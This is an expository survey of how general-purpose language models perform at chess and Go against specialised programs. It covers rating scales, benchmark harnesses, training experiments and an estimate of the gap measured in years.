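chance of winning (%) = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c)) − 1)

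where *c* is Stockfish's evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A blunder lowers the chance by at least 30 percentage points. From a level position, this means going from 50% to 20%, which corresponds to *c* = −377, or giving away nearly four pawns' worth of material or position. At the low setting, o4-mini made an error of this size about once every nine moves. At medium it was once every 24.

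The written analysis does not always determine the move. Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained copies of a 7-billion-parameter language model on different kinds of chess data, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. One copy had first learned to name the best move at once. During reinforcement learning its moves improved, but they often had little to do with the working that preceded them. The researchers suspect that the model was justifying moves it had in effect already chosen. Another copy had first learned to write out the best sequence of four to six moves, and its working continued to match its answers. (A second language model judged whether they matched, so the measurement is itself imperfect.)

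The same researchers also tried to teach search explicitly. They used a program to turn Stockfish's search into training text, including the branches that alpha-beta pruning would cut. Training on this text alone made the model worse. The model soon learned the stock phrases. After training, a smaller model could predict 71% of the tokens with more than 99.5% confidence. The difficult part, the moves and evaluations, made up little of the text.

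A language model can also play chess reasonably well without writing out a search. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, had an estimated rating of around 1700 when it continued a game with just the next move (Acher, 2023, cited in Dionisopoulos et al.). Its chess ability must already have been in its weights, so what a model learns in training matters.

### Training that does not reward winning

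Most of a language model's training consists of predicting the next token in existing text. For a text with tokens t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on, training reduces

loss = −Σ log p(tᵢ | all earlier tokens)

which is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that actually follows. When the text is a chess game, the formula rewards the model for predicting the move the player made, and the move's quality does not enter into it. Suppose that 70% of the players who reached a certain position made a natural move that loses a knight, and 30% found the right one. The loss is lowest when the model gives the two moves probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, so its first choice will be the mistake. AlphaGo Zero's loss function, in contrast, included the result of the game and the findings of a search.

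Chess is also a small part of what a language model learns. Rosenblat (2026) argues in *When Smaller Models Win* that most of a chatbot's parameters and training went into abilities that are useless for chess. The reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models rewards correct answers, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues note that research on it has mostly focused on subjects such as mathematics and programming.

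If training is the problem, the same kind of network should play well after training on good chess data. Ruoss and colleagues (2024) at DeepMind tested this by training a transformer with 270 million parameters on 15 billion examples to predict Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a given move. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the best, without looking further ahead. Dionisopoulos and colleagues report that it reached a blitz (fast chess) rating of 2895 on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Hwang and colleagues, who used a network from the same work, give its rating as 2299, which is below that level. The difference probably reflects different opponents.

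Junkin and Nathanson tested a model closer to a chatbot. They took a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama language model already trained on ordinary text and trained it further on chess positions labelled with Stockfish's best move. Like a chatbot, the model processed each position from left to right as a string of characters. It chose Stockfish's move in about 0.6% of test positions before the chess training and in 58% afterwards. Its moves were legal 99.9% of the time. The researchers estimated its rating at 2630, based on 1,000 games against each of 11 levels of Stockfish.

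They also trained a smaller network on complete games written as lists of moves. This network had to reconstruct the board before it could judge a position. It matched Stockfish's choice 40% of the time and was about 500 points weaker than the Llama model. The comparison is loose because the two networks differed in size and earlier training, and each result comes from a single run. A closer comparison also favoured training on positions. A network of the smaller size trained that way matched Stockfish more than 60% of the time, although it could read the whole string at once.

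These results largely rule out the transformer architecture as the reason chatbots play chess poorly, since a transformer can learn enough chess to play very well and can read a board as text. The chess-trained networks still had two advantages. The Llama model's prompt listed the legal moves, which the *Game Arena* prompt does not. Its training also failed to converge with the ordinary tokeniser, so Junkin and Nathanson changed the tokeniser to treat every character separately. Chatbots normally read FEN through a tokeniser designed for prose, which may explain some of their weakness.

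Search is still part of the explanation in these experiments. Like the chess network inside QUEEN, these networks learned from the results of earlier searches, in this case Stockfish's. A chatbot's training data contains far less material of that quality.

### Adding chess to a language model

Several groups have tried to supply the missing training while keeping the model's ability to reason in words. They combine supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce worked examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and training makes the better ones more likely.

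Hwang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to three language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 19,200 positions from Lichess puzzles. Their method has the model answer the same puzzle several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. If only the correct move earns a point and every attempt is wrong, all the scores are 0 and the model learns nothing from that puzzle. So the researchers also tried a graded reward, which scores each move by the chance of winning after it, as estimated by the network from Ruoss and colleagues. Four wrong moves might then score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. The average is 0.5, so training favours the first and discourages the last two.

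The graded reward generally worked better, and two of the three models learned nothing useful without it. But all three levelled off at solving 25–30% of the test puzzles, while chess networks rated 1800 solve about 66%. The researchers then fine-tuned two of the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 before the reinforcement learning. The models' reasoning became more thorough, but their accuracy levelled off in the same range, and one of them did worse than before.

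Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models lacked basic knowledge of chess, and that reinforcement learning mainly strengthens abilities a model already has. The models' failure at updating positions supports this, as does another test in which they had to pick the better of two moves. The versions trained to follow instructions were right 52–54% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

Tang and colleagues had more success by supplying the knowledge first. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash Stockfish's solutions to about 39,000 puzzles and told it to write explanations as if it were working out the answers itself. They then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on these explanations, which raised its accuracy from almost zero to 40.9%. With 16,000 explanations it had reached only 29.7%, and the researchers saw no sign that the gains were levelling off.

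Reinforcement learning on fresh puzzles then raised the accuracy of the model, C1-4B, to 48.1%, so the earlier plateau was not a general limit on reinforcement learning in chess. Accuracy rose from 51% to 65% on beginners' puzzles but fell from 26% to 22% on expert puzzles. There were only 100 expert puzzles, so that fall could easily be chance, but the model showed no sign of progress on them.

Success at puzzles has not carried over to whole games. C1-4B lost all 32 of its games in the study by Bhaskar and colleagues. The best model that Dionisopoulos and colleagues trained beat gpt-oss-120b, a much larger OpenAI model with downloadable weights, on several chess tasks, but it did poorly in full games against o3. They suspect that it was weak in the opening because its training had concentrated on positions from later in the game. General-purpose models, by contrast, tend to go wrong after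 the opening.

ChessLLM, a 3-billion-parameter language model, learned to play complete games after fine-tuning on positions labelled by Stockfish. Its developers rated it at 1788. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, recalculated the rating from its matches against Stockfish's three lowest levels and got 1530. Even that figure is generous, because the model had up to ten attempts at each move. Hwang and colleagues warn that this kind of training can also damage a model's ordinary language, turning its answers into fragments of chess notation, which would make the model less general.

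### Brittle skills

In a study published in May 2026, Ethan Tang (not the Tang who led the work on C1-4B) examined whether high puzzle scores show that a language model understands chess. He trained KinGPT, a tiny network with 25 million parameters, only on positions and their best moves. It cannot explain a move or hold a conversation. He then compared it with larger models on 600 positions from puzzles that end in checkmate within three moves. One of the larger models, ChessGPT, is RedPajama trained further on chess games, puzzles, commentary and websites.

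| Model | Parameters | Best move found | Legal move given |
|---|---|---|---|
| KinGPT, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions | 25 million | 81.7% | 98.5% |
| KinGPT, trained on 54,681 positions from Stockfish games | 25 million | 2.2% | 28.3% |
| ChessGPT-Base | 3 billion | 27.9% | 83.7% |
| RedPajama, a general language model | 3 billion | 1.2% | 19.3% |

A third version of KinGPT, trained on both sets of positions, also outscored C1-4B across 20 types of puzzle, by 70.3% to 53.6%. The two models were tested on different samples of puzzles, because the C1-4B sample was not public, but the gap is larger than the statistical uncertainty.

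Small changes to the prompt had large and erratic effects. Stating the number of moves to checkmate raised OpenLLaMA's share of legal moves from 5.5% to 20.0% but lowered RedPajama's from 19.3% to 3.1%, although the two models are about the same size and were trained on the same text. ChessGPT's developers had reported that such a hint raised its accuracy by 45 percentage points. On Tang's puzzles, the gain was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

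Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores of chess-trained language models. His results show that a high puzzle score is poor evidence of wider chess ability, because a network with almost no wider ability can get one. They do not show how C1-4B or ChessGPT finds its moves, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. It is also hard to tell why the version trained on games failed. It had less than half a percent as many training positions as the version trained on puzzles, so it may have had too little data.

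Pattern-matching need not be brittle. The transformer that Ruoss and colleagues trained also chooses moves without searching, yet it plays whole games very well. It learned from more than a thousand times as many examples as KinGPT. The chess-trained language models may therefore be weak less because they rely on patterns than because they learned them from too few positions, mostly from puzzles.

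## Chess: how the gap is measured and how it has changed

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was the highest-rated general-purpose model on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* in mid-November 2026. The table compares it with four other models and gives rough equivalents of their ratings on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation.

| Model and reasoning setting | Rating | 95% confidence interval | Games | FIDE estimate |
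|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 2243 | 2038 to 2449 | 13 | 2132 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 2178 | 1973 to 2384 | 18 | 2040 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1996 | 1895 to 2096 | 61 | 1763 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 1867 | 1637 to 2098 | 11 | 1652 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 1587 | 1416 to 1758 | 23 | none |

GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, was not yet on the list.

A player rated about 2130 on the FIDE scale beats most club players and loses to most professionals. The best chess programs are far stronger. Stockfish 17.1 was rated 3653 in March 2026 by CCRL, a group that runs matches between chess programs. The 1,410-point difference between that rating and the model's 2243 means very little, because the two ratings come from different scales and the model's rating depends on the harness.

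### How the harness changes a rating

Harnesses differ in how much of the game they show the model. ChessBenchLLM, the project behind the Lichess Classical list, supplies the position in FEN, a text drawing of the board, the moves so far and the model's reasoning from earlier turns. Game Arena supplies only the FEN line and the moves so far. In LLM Chess, Kolasani and colleagues' benchmark, the model has to request the board and the legal moves, and it never receives the earlier moves.

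Kolasani and colleagues measured the effect of such choices by changing them and replaying 30 games against an opponent that moved at random. With the standard harness, o4-mini at its low reasoning setting scored 22 points out of 30. The same model scored 29 when the prompt supplied the board and the legal moves directly, which raised its Elo lead over the random player from about 175 points to about 585.

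Without the list of legal moves, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 18.5 points to 11, while o4-mini's rose from 22 to 26. Thirty games are too few to conclude that o4-mini plays better without the list, but it clearly did not depend on the list as Grok 3 Mini seems to have.

The rule for illegal moves can matter even more. ChessBenchLLM allows one retry, and a second illegal attempt loses the game, while Game Arena allows three retries. The Lichess Classical list shows how often each model's first attempt was legal. If we assume that a retry is as likely to fail as a first attempt, we can use these rates to estimate roughly how many 40-move games each model would forfeit under different rules.

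| Model | Legal first attempts | Forfeits with no retry | With one retry | With three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (high) | 99.7% | 11% | 0.04% | almost none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (high) | 98.2% | 52% | 1.3% | almost none |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 86.9% | 99.6% | 50% | 1.2% |

A model that misreads a position will probably misread it again, so the true figures with retries are higher. Even so, a model like GPT-4 could play the same moves and lose half its games under one rule but almost none under another.

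GPT-4 has a rating of 6 on the Lichess Classical list, while a program that picks its moves at random has 400, partly because the random program chooses only among legal moves and so never forfeits. ChessBenchLLM sets no minimum rating, because a minimum would hide the differences between weak models, and many of the older models have negative ratings.

Ratings also vary widely with the token budget, meaning how much a model may write before it moves. On the same list, Gemini 3 Pro is rated 1963 at its high reasoning setting and 623 at medium. The high setting cost about $2.19 a game and the medium one $0.26. More reasoning does not always raise the rating. GPT-5.6 Sol is rated 1225 at low, 1507 at medium, 1587 at high and 1495 at the highest setting. GPT-5.5 does best at the lowest of the four settings, where it is rated 523.

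Long reasoning can also make a model lose games for reasons unrelated to chess. Kolasani and colleagues found that OpenAI's models were more likely to time out at higher reasoning settings. The researchers excluded games that timed out from the tests against the random player but included them in those against a chess engine.

### Anchors, scales and sample sizes

ChessBenchLLM calculates the models' ratings from game results, keeping the ratings of its anchor players fixed. The anchors are the random player, Eubos (a program that searches) and Maia (a family of neural networks trained to play like humans of a given level).

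Eubos, the strongest of these anchors, has a fixed rating of 2357. It had won 63 of its 64 games on the list and drawn the other. If Gemini 4 Carbon's rating of 2243 is right, the model should score about 34% against Eubos. Eubos's record would therefore be very surprising if it had mostly played the top models, but expected if it had mostly played opponents rated around 1500. The list does not break the games down by opponent, so we can't tell which is the case, and the ratings near 2200 may be too high.

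LLM Chess uses a different anchor, the program Komodo Dragon 1, which has adjustable levels. Kolasani and colleagues rated level 1 at 250 on the Chess.com scale and added 125 points for each further level. Their ratings therefore depend on that conversion as well as on the models' results.

The same program can have very different ratings on different lists. Maia-1100 is named for the human level it imitates, but its rating is fixed at 1628 on the Lichess Classical list and is 1979 on *Chess Playing on Maia 1100*, a Wizwand page that collects benchmark results. A model that matched Maia-1100 could truthfully be given a rating of 1100, 1628 or 1979.

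An Elo rating describes results within one pool of players. Lichess and Chess.com have different members, FIDE rates games played in person at tournaments, and CCRL rates programs that play other programs. The notes to LLM Chess' *Leaderboard* warn that ratings from different pools are not comparable. Carlsen's FIDE rating of 2840 in December 2025 and Stockfish's 3653 also come from different pools. Stockfish would certainly beat him, but the 813-point difference does not give his expected score.

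Subtracting a fixed correction does not solve the problem. ChessBenchLLM estimates FIDE ratings from a survey of human players, and the correction changes with the level:

| Lichess Classical | FIDE estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1816 | 1560 | 256 |
| 1996 | 1763 | 233 |
| 2101 | 1927 | 174 |
| 2243 | 2132 | 111 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is 247 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on the Lichess scale and 369 points ahead after conversion to FIDE ratings. The survey used for the conversion covers only Lichess ratings from 1715 to 2500, so GPT-5.6 Sol has no FIDE estimate. The survey is also of human players, and ChessBenchLLM's developer predicts that language models would do worse against people than their ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

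Small samples add further uncertainty. Kolasani and colleagues use a standard formula for the error in a rating:

standard error = (400/ln 10) / √(Σ E(1 − E))

E is the model's expected score in a game, and the sum runs over all its games. A game against an equal opponent adds 0.25 to the sum. A game against an opponent 664 points stronger adds only 0.02, because the result is almost certain beforehand and so provides little information.

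In the October 2026 study by Bhaskar and colleagues, each model played four games against each of eight programs. Four of the programs were rated 2597 or higher, so Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated 2201, had little chance against those four. For Gemini, the sum in the formula is 3.8 and the standard error is 89 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 2026 to 2376. A rating of 2201 corresponds to about 10 points from the 32 games, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 2071 to about 7.5, so the results of two or three games account for the 130-point gap between the two models. Bhaskar and colleagues wanted to run more games, but one with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost over $15.

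Informal tests are much weaker evidence. The post *chatgpt is about fide 1600* bases its rating of GPT-5.5 on a single win against Stockfish at skill level 6, after a few attempts. Counting one success and ignoring the failures before it would make almost any player look strong. The Lichess Classical list rates the same model at 523 or lower, depending on the setting, after 181 games in total with reasoning switched on.

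### Three results for Gemini 3.1 Pro

In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro was rated 2201 in one study and 1149 on another benchmark. In a third test, it appeared about level with Stockfish set to 2200. Differences in set-up explain much, but not all, of the variation in these results.

The 2201 rating on the Lichess scale comes from full games run by Bhaskar and colleagues. Gemini used its high reasoning setting and had no list of legal moves. The prompt contained the current and earlier positions in FEN, with instructions to give a move, a written analysis and an expected line of play. The games started from two common openings, and Gemini played each colour in turn.

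The Lichess Classical list has Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2178 on the high setting and 2037 on medium. The list and the study used different harnesses and mostly different opponents, so their agreement makes a rating of around 2000 to 2300 on a Lichess scale fairly credible. However, they disagree on GPT-5.6 Sol, which at the high setting is at 2071 in the study and 1587 on the list, a difference too large to be due to chance alone.

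The comparison with Stockfish set to 2200 comes from *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), which studied deception among groups of AI agents and used Gemini playing alone as a baseline. On each turn, Gemini chose from two to four moves of differing quality, which Stockfish supplied in shuffled order and without scores. Gemini therefore only had to recognise a good move among these few, rather than find one among the thirty or so that are usually legal, and it could not make an illegal move.

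The games began after a ready-made opening and ran for at most 20 more moves. Le Mercier and colleagues then had Stockfish evaluate the position. The median evaluation over 20 games was 0, which means an even position, but neither side had to turn an advantage into a win or play a long endgame. General-purpose models tend to play much worse late in the game, so stopping early probably helped Gemini.

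Choosing from the menu still required chess judgement. A player that picked moves from it at random was at least 1,000 centipawns behind in the median game, even against Stockfish set to 1320. Gemini picked the best available move 71% of the time. This supports the view that Gemini is much better than a beginner, but it does not show that Gemini would score 50% in full games against Stockfish at that setting.

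The 1149 figure is much harder to interpret. *ChessBench* (2026), a short paper credited to Claude.ai, reports it from the website ChessBench, which is apparently unrelated to ChessBenchLLM. The paper treats 1149 as the strength of a novice or casual player but does not specify the opponents or anchors, the reasoning setting, or the number of retries.

A shift in the scale cannot be the whole explanation, because lowering every model's rating by the same amount would leave the distances between models about the same. ChessBench puts Gemini 3.1 Pro only 30 points above GPT-5.5, which has 1119, while the Lichess Classical list puts them more than 1,600 points apart.

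Forfeits could compress the ratings in this way. ChessBench measures coherence by multiplying the share of legal moves by the share of games without an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a coherence of 0.81, so up to 19% of its games contained an illegal move. If Gemini forfeited 19% of its games and won all the others, it would score 81%, which the Elo formula converts into a lead of about 250 points over its opponents. If those opponents averaged 900, forfeits at that rate would limit Gemini's rating to about 1150.

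This is only a possible explanation, since the average strength of the opponents is unknown. The result for Claude Opus also suggests that the harness was unusual. According to *ChessBench*, only 8% of its moves were legal when it was not given the legal moves, and 73% when it was. On the Lichess Classical list, every version of Claude Opus made a legal first attempt at least 85% of the time without being given the legal moves. *ChessBench* concludes from the 8% that frontier models lack an adequate internal picture of the board, but the much higher figures elsewhere suggest that the way the harness presented the game was at least partly responsible for the low figure.

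The ratings of 2201 and 2178 are the most useful for estimating the gap because both come from full games against opponents with known Lichess ratings. The 1149 rating is useful only for comparing models within ChessBench.

### From GPT-3.5 to Gemini 4

The Lichess Classical list is the most consistent record over time because it rates models from 2022 to 2026 on one scale. The table gives each model's rating at its best setting.

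| Model | Released | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | November 2022 | −500 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | September 2023 | 1643 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 148 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1334 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 1963 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 2178 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 2243 |

Early chatbots could barely finish a game of chess. LLM Chess began when its developer, Maxim Saplin, tried to have two language models play each other and never got a complete game. He then matched models against a player that chose its moves at random, which anyone with reasonable chess skills would beat, and the models failed badly. On the Lichess Classical list, GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 284 of its 299 games, and fewer than half of its first attempts at a move were legal.

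GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, which played by continuing the written record of a game, was an exception. Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games between GPT models and chess programs for *Debunking the Chessboard* (2023), and estimates of GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's rating at the time reached 1750. No model on the Lichess Classical list had a higher rating until Gemini 3 Pro, more than two years later. In November 2026, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct was still the best model without reasoning, and it cost under four cents a game.

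OpenAI's later chat models lost this ability, although they were better at most other things. GPT-4o, for example, has a rating of −53. General-purpose models can therefore get worse at chess from one generation to the next, so release date alone is a poor guide to their playing strength.

Language models from the same period rated much higher on chess puzzles than in full games. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 puzzles and converted the results to an "adjusted Elo". GPT-4o solved 50.1% of them and received 1790, while GPT-4 solved 19.5% and received 1047. Their ratings in full games are more than 1,000 points lower. A player who finds the right move in half of all puzzles can still lose nearly every game, because a single blunder or illegal move is enough to lose.

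Reasoning models improved on earlier results in 2025. That August, the competition website Kaggle, which Google owns, held an exhibition tournament between eight general-purpose models. OpenAI's o3 won, beating xAI's Grok 4 in the final by 4–0. Magnus Carlsen estimated o3's rating at about 1200. A chess columnist in The Spectator called the play of language models "woeful" but noted that most games at least ended in checkmate instead of disqualification.

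Saplin's *Can LLMs Play Chess?* reported in September 2025 that the newest models, such as GPT-5, could beat an average Chess.com player. In December, Kolasani and colleagues reported in the LLM Chess paper that o3, at its low reasoning setting, reached a rating of 758 on the Chess.com scale after playing the Komodo Dragon engine at levels from 250 to 1375. They describe this as slightly above the site's average and far below a human master.

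The 758 is compatible with Carlsen's 1200 and the 1334 on the Lichess Classical list, because the three numbers are on different scales and a low reasoning setting handicapped o3 in LLM Chess. On all three scales, o3 played at the level of an ordinary amateur.

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports poorer results for language models. In more than 800 games across four modes of play, none of the 13 models tested beat Maia-1100, and some lost to a player that moved at random. The paper appeared in July 2026, but the ratings on Wizwand that seem to come from it date from September 2025, before Gemini 3 Pro was released. They rank Gemini 2.5 Pro first among the language models, with a rating of 1450 after only four games.

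The result no longer holds for the best models. On the Lichess Classical list, Gemini 4 Carbon is rated 615 points above Maia-1100, which gives it an expected score of 97% against it. Claude Fable 5.2 is rated 239 points above Maia-1100, which gives it an expected score of about 80%.

In Game Arena, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues compared 11 models from early 2026 over many more games. Each pair played 40 games, so each model played 400. The ratings start from 0 for the weakest model and have margins of error of roughly 100 points either way. The right-hand column gives the same models' ratings, at their best setting, on the Lichess Classical list.

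| Model | Game Arena | Lichess Classical |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | 1963 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 1866 |
| o3 | 1009 | 1334 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 1072 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | 1445 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 1010 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −55 |

Google's models are at the top of both lists and DeepSeek V3.2 is at the bottom, but the gaps between the other models differ greatly from one list to the other. GPT-5.2 is 697 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 in Game Arena and 62 points ahead on the Lichess Classical list. Grok 4.1 Fast is well behind o3 on one list and ahead of it on the other. Game Arena used each company's default settings, while ChessBenchLLM tested Claude Opus 4.5 at high reasoning, which probably explains much of its better result there.

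Repeating the Game Arena matches from 20 common openings hardly changed the order. The two Gemini models swapped places, but they had been only 28 points apart.

Progress at the top seems to have slowed for now. The best rating rose by 215 points between the release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro three months later. Over the following nine months it rose by 65, less than the uncertainty in either rating. Gemini 4 Carbon may do better, because it had played only one game at its high reasoning setting by mid-November. It was already much cheaper to run, with a rating of 2243 at about $0.35 a game, compared with 2178 at $3.95 a game for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

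### What a gap of 786 points means

Bhaskar and colleagues placed general-purpose models and specialised systems on one scale, so here subtraction is legitimate. Leela, the chess network inside QUEEN, has a rating of about 2987 when it plays without search. Gemini 3.1 Pro has 2201. The difference is 786 points, and Gemini's expected score is

1/(1 + 10^(786/400)) = 1/(1 + 92.3) ≈ 0.011

or about 1%. In a match of 100 games Gemini could expect one point, perhaps from two draws.

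Bhaskar and colleagues also tested the models on 1,000 positions from human games, counting a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected score by at least ten percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a mistake in 11% of the positions, GPT-5.6 Sol in 13% and QUEEN in 3%. At that rate, Gemini makes four or five mistakes in a 40-move game and QUEEN about one. Most of Gemini's moves are fine, but a few mistakes are enough to lose the game against a player that rarely makes them.

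The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and the strongest chess engines is larger than 786 points, because Leela is stronger when it searches, and Stockfish at full strength is stronger than Leela without search. The full gap is hard to measure because this would take a chain of intermediate opponents, and each link adds error. Gemini 3.1 Pro is also more than 500 points below the median grandmaster, whose Lichess blitz rating is 2730.

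### How many years behind

Chess programs reached human levels of play over several decades, so the gap can be expressed in years. In the United States, an expert is rated 2000 to 2199 and a master at least 2200. Northwestern University's Chess 4.6 and its successor were playing at expert level by about 1977 to 1979. In 1983, Bell Labs' Belle became the first machine to earn the master title.

Gemini 4 Carbon's estimated FIDE rating is 2132. American ratings tend to be higher than FIDE ratings, perhaps by 50 to 100 points, so the model is near the American boundary between expert and master. Specialised systems first played at that level between the late 1970s and 1983. General-purpose models are therefore about 43 to 49 years behind.

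The confidence interval widens the range a little. Its lower end, 2038 on the Lichess scale, converts to about 1825 on the FIDE scale, a level that programs reached in the mid-1970s. Its upper end is in the master range and points to the mid-1980s. A cautious estimate of the gap is therefore 40 to 50 years.

Several other things could shift the estimate:

- The survey used for the conversion describes humans, and models may do worse against people than a human with the same Lichess rating would.
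- The top of the Lichess Classical list may be too high, given Eubos's record.
- Human rating pools drift over time, so 2200 in 1983 and 2200 in 2026 are not exactly the same strength.

A 100-point error of this kind would change the estimated gap by only two or three years, because programs took roughly five years to gain the 200 points between expert and master. Treating Gemini 3.1 Pro's ChessBench score of 1149 as a FIDE rating would have a larger effect. It would put the model about 60 years behind specialised programs, since MIT's Mac Hack beat a tournament player rated 1510 in 1967.

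The lag has probably shrunk since 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct's Lichess rating of 1643 is below the survey's range, but it suggests a FIDE level under 1500. Programs played at about that strength around 1970, which would have put general-purpose models a little over 50 years behind. In the three years since 2023, these models have improved as much as specialised systems did in about a decade.

So far, the time to parity can be estimated only for expert level. If Gemini 3.1 Pro's estimated FIDE rating of 2040 is right, general-purpose models reached that level in February 2026, some 47 to 49 years after specialised systems did. Whether any of them has reached master level is too close to call. They have not yet reached world-champion level, 29 years after Deep Blue did so in 1997.

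## Go and poker: two more games with superhuman specialists

In Go, general-purpose models seem to do even worse than in chess, although few people have tested them. In poker, the best general-purpose models lose to a leading specialised program about as fast as the 2018 champion program did.

### Go: a strong program and very weak chatbots

KataGo, a free program that David Wu released in 2019, is the usual standard of strength in Go. Like AlphaGo Zero, it combines self-play with Monte Carlo tree search. Even the best humans now need a head start against it. In 2026 Shin Jin-seo, widely regarded as the strongest human player, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone handicap, meaning he had two stones on the board before KataGo's first move.

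Full games between general-purpose models and Go programs are scarce. Zommers, in *LLM Go Tournament (Baduk, Weiqi)*, describes a small tournament from 2025 in which OpenAI's GPT-4o played ten games against KataGo and ten against Wally, a 400-line program from 1981 that knows only seven patterns. GPT-4o lost all twenty. Wally's rank is 30 kyu, that of someone who has just learned the rules. (Kyu ranks count down to 1 as players improve, and dan ranks then count up from 1 to 9.)

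A player lost the game after three illegal attempts, so some tournament results are weak evidence of who played better. Grok 4 Fast lost a game to o4-mini this way while in the better position. GPT-4o was also far behind, by an estimated 61 points against Wally and 178 against KataGo. These games were apparently played on the full 19 × 19 board, since a 13 × 13 board has only 169 points.

GPT-4o is not a reasoning model, and it is also terrible at chess. None of the reasoning models in the tournament played Wally or KataGo, but Zommers estimates that even the strongest of these models would rank in the bottom 5% of human players.

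The evidence from small boards is just as limited. In an informal tournament on 9 × 9 boards, where each pair played only one game, GPT-5 beat three older OpenAI models and a player that moved at random, but lost to a human beginner. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored no better than the random player.

Tests of single positions are larger. In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 positions and counted a move as correct if it was among the candidates (up to ten) that KataGo had listed. They compared the models with versions of KataGo trained to imitate humans of a given rank.

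| Player | Correct moves |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.6% |
| o1-mini | 27.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.3% |
| KataGo imitating 18-kyu beginners | 67.4% |
| KataGo imitating 9-dan players | 87.8% |
| LoGos, a language model retrained for Go | 88.6% |

A player makes about 75 moves in a typical game. At these rates Claude 3.7 Sonnet would choose a move outside KataGo's list about 49 times, and the imitation beginner about 24 times.

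All these general-purpose models date from 2025 or earlier. General-purpose models have since become much better at chess, so those of late 2026 may also be much better at Go, but the published tests do not settle this. Some recent work studies something other than playing strength. *TsuGO* (2026), for instance, studies how models organise a search, using puzzles about whether a group of stones can survive.

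### Why Go may be harder than chess for a text model

Ma and colleagues estimate that a typical game of Go lasts 150 moves, compared with 80 in chess. Each turn also offers far more choices, so there are roughly 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^124 of chess. Beginners do not search far ahead either, so the size of the game does not explain why a chatbot plays worse than they do.

The capture rule is a more likely cause. A connected group of stones stays on the board as long as at least one point next to it is empty. When the opponent fills the last empty point, the whole group is removed. A chess move changes two squares, or at most four, whereas one move in Go can remove a dozen stones. To see whether a move captures a group, a player has to check every point next to that group.

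A list of moves makes this harder, because the model must work out every earlier capture to know where the stones are. Ma and colleagues first gave their model, LoGos, games in this form, and its accuracy fell as the games got longer. When they added the current board as a grid of numbers, its accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves.

Language models can learn Go's capture rule. *Empowering LLMs in Decision Games through Algorithmic Data Synthesis* (2025) reports that Llama 2, a small model from 2023, never correctly predicted the board after a move before it was trained on Go. After training, it was right 99.44% of the time. The researchers found teaching a language model to play Go so demanding that they tested only side tasks like this one.

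Written explanations of Go are also scarce. Ma and colleagues collected more than five million game records but only 100,000 positions with commentary. They therefore had KataGo analyse ten million positions and turned its output into worked examples. They trained LoGos on these and on examples of reasoning in mathematics and programming, then trained it further with reinforcement learning on Go positions.

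Without the worked examples, reinforcement learning never brought a model up to the level of the imitation beginner. A 7-billion-parameter model reached 88% when the examples included the analysis, but levelled off below 50% when they gave only the best move.

LoGos counts as a specialised system at Go, as QUEEN does at chess, but it kept its other abilities. Its larger version solved 96.5% of problems on MATH, a standard mathematics test, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary chat model built on the same base. One network can therefore have both specialised and general skills, and chatbots' weakness at Go and chess probably comes mostly from their training.

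Ma and colleagues describe LoGos as playing at a professional level, but the test of single positions cannot establish that. Its lead of 0.8 percentage points over the 9-dan imitation is smaller than the statistical error. The test also gives full marks for any move on KataGo's list, though a professional would not treat the tenth-best move as equal to the best.

LoGos is also worse at explaining its moves than at choosing them. Strong amateurs who reviewed its answers accepted 218 of 226 moves, but judged the explanation correct for only 121 of those. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026) reports that a version of LoGos tended to favour moves it labelled as atari, a threat to capture on the next turn, even when the reference evaluation ranked another move higher.

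### The holes in KataGo's play

KataGo is superhuman against opponents who play normal Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo, so only the attacker learned. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, yet human amateurs could easily beat the attacker.

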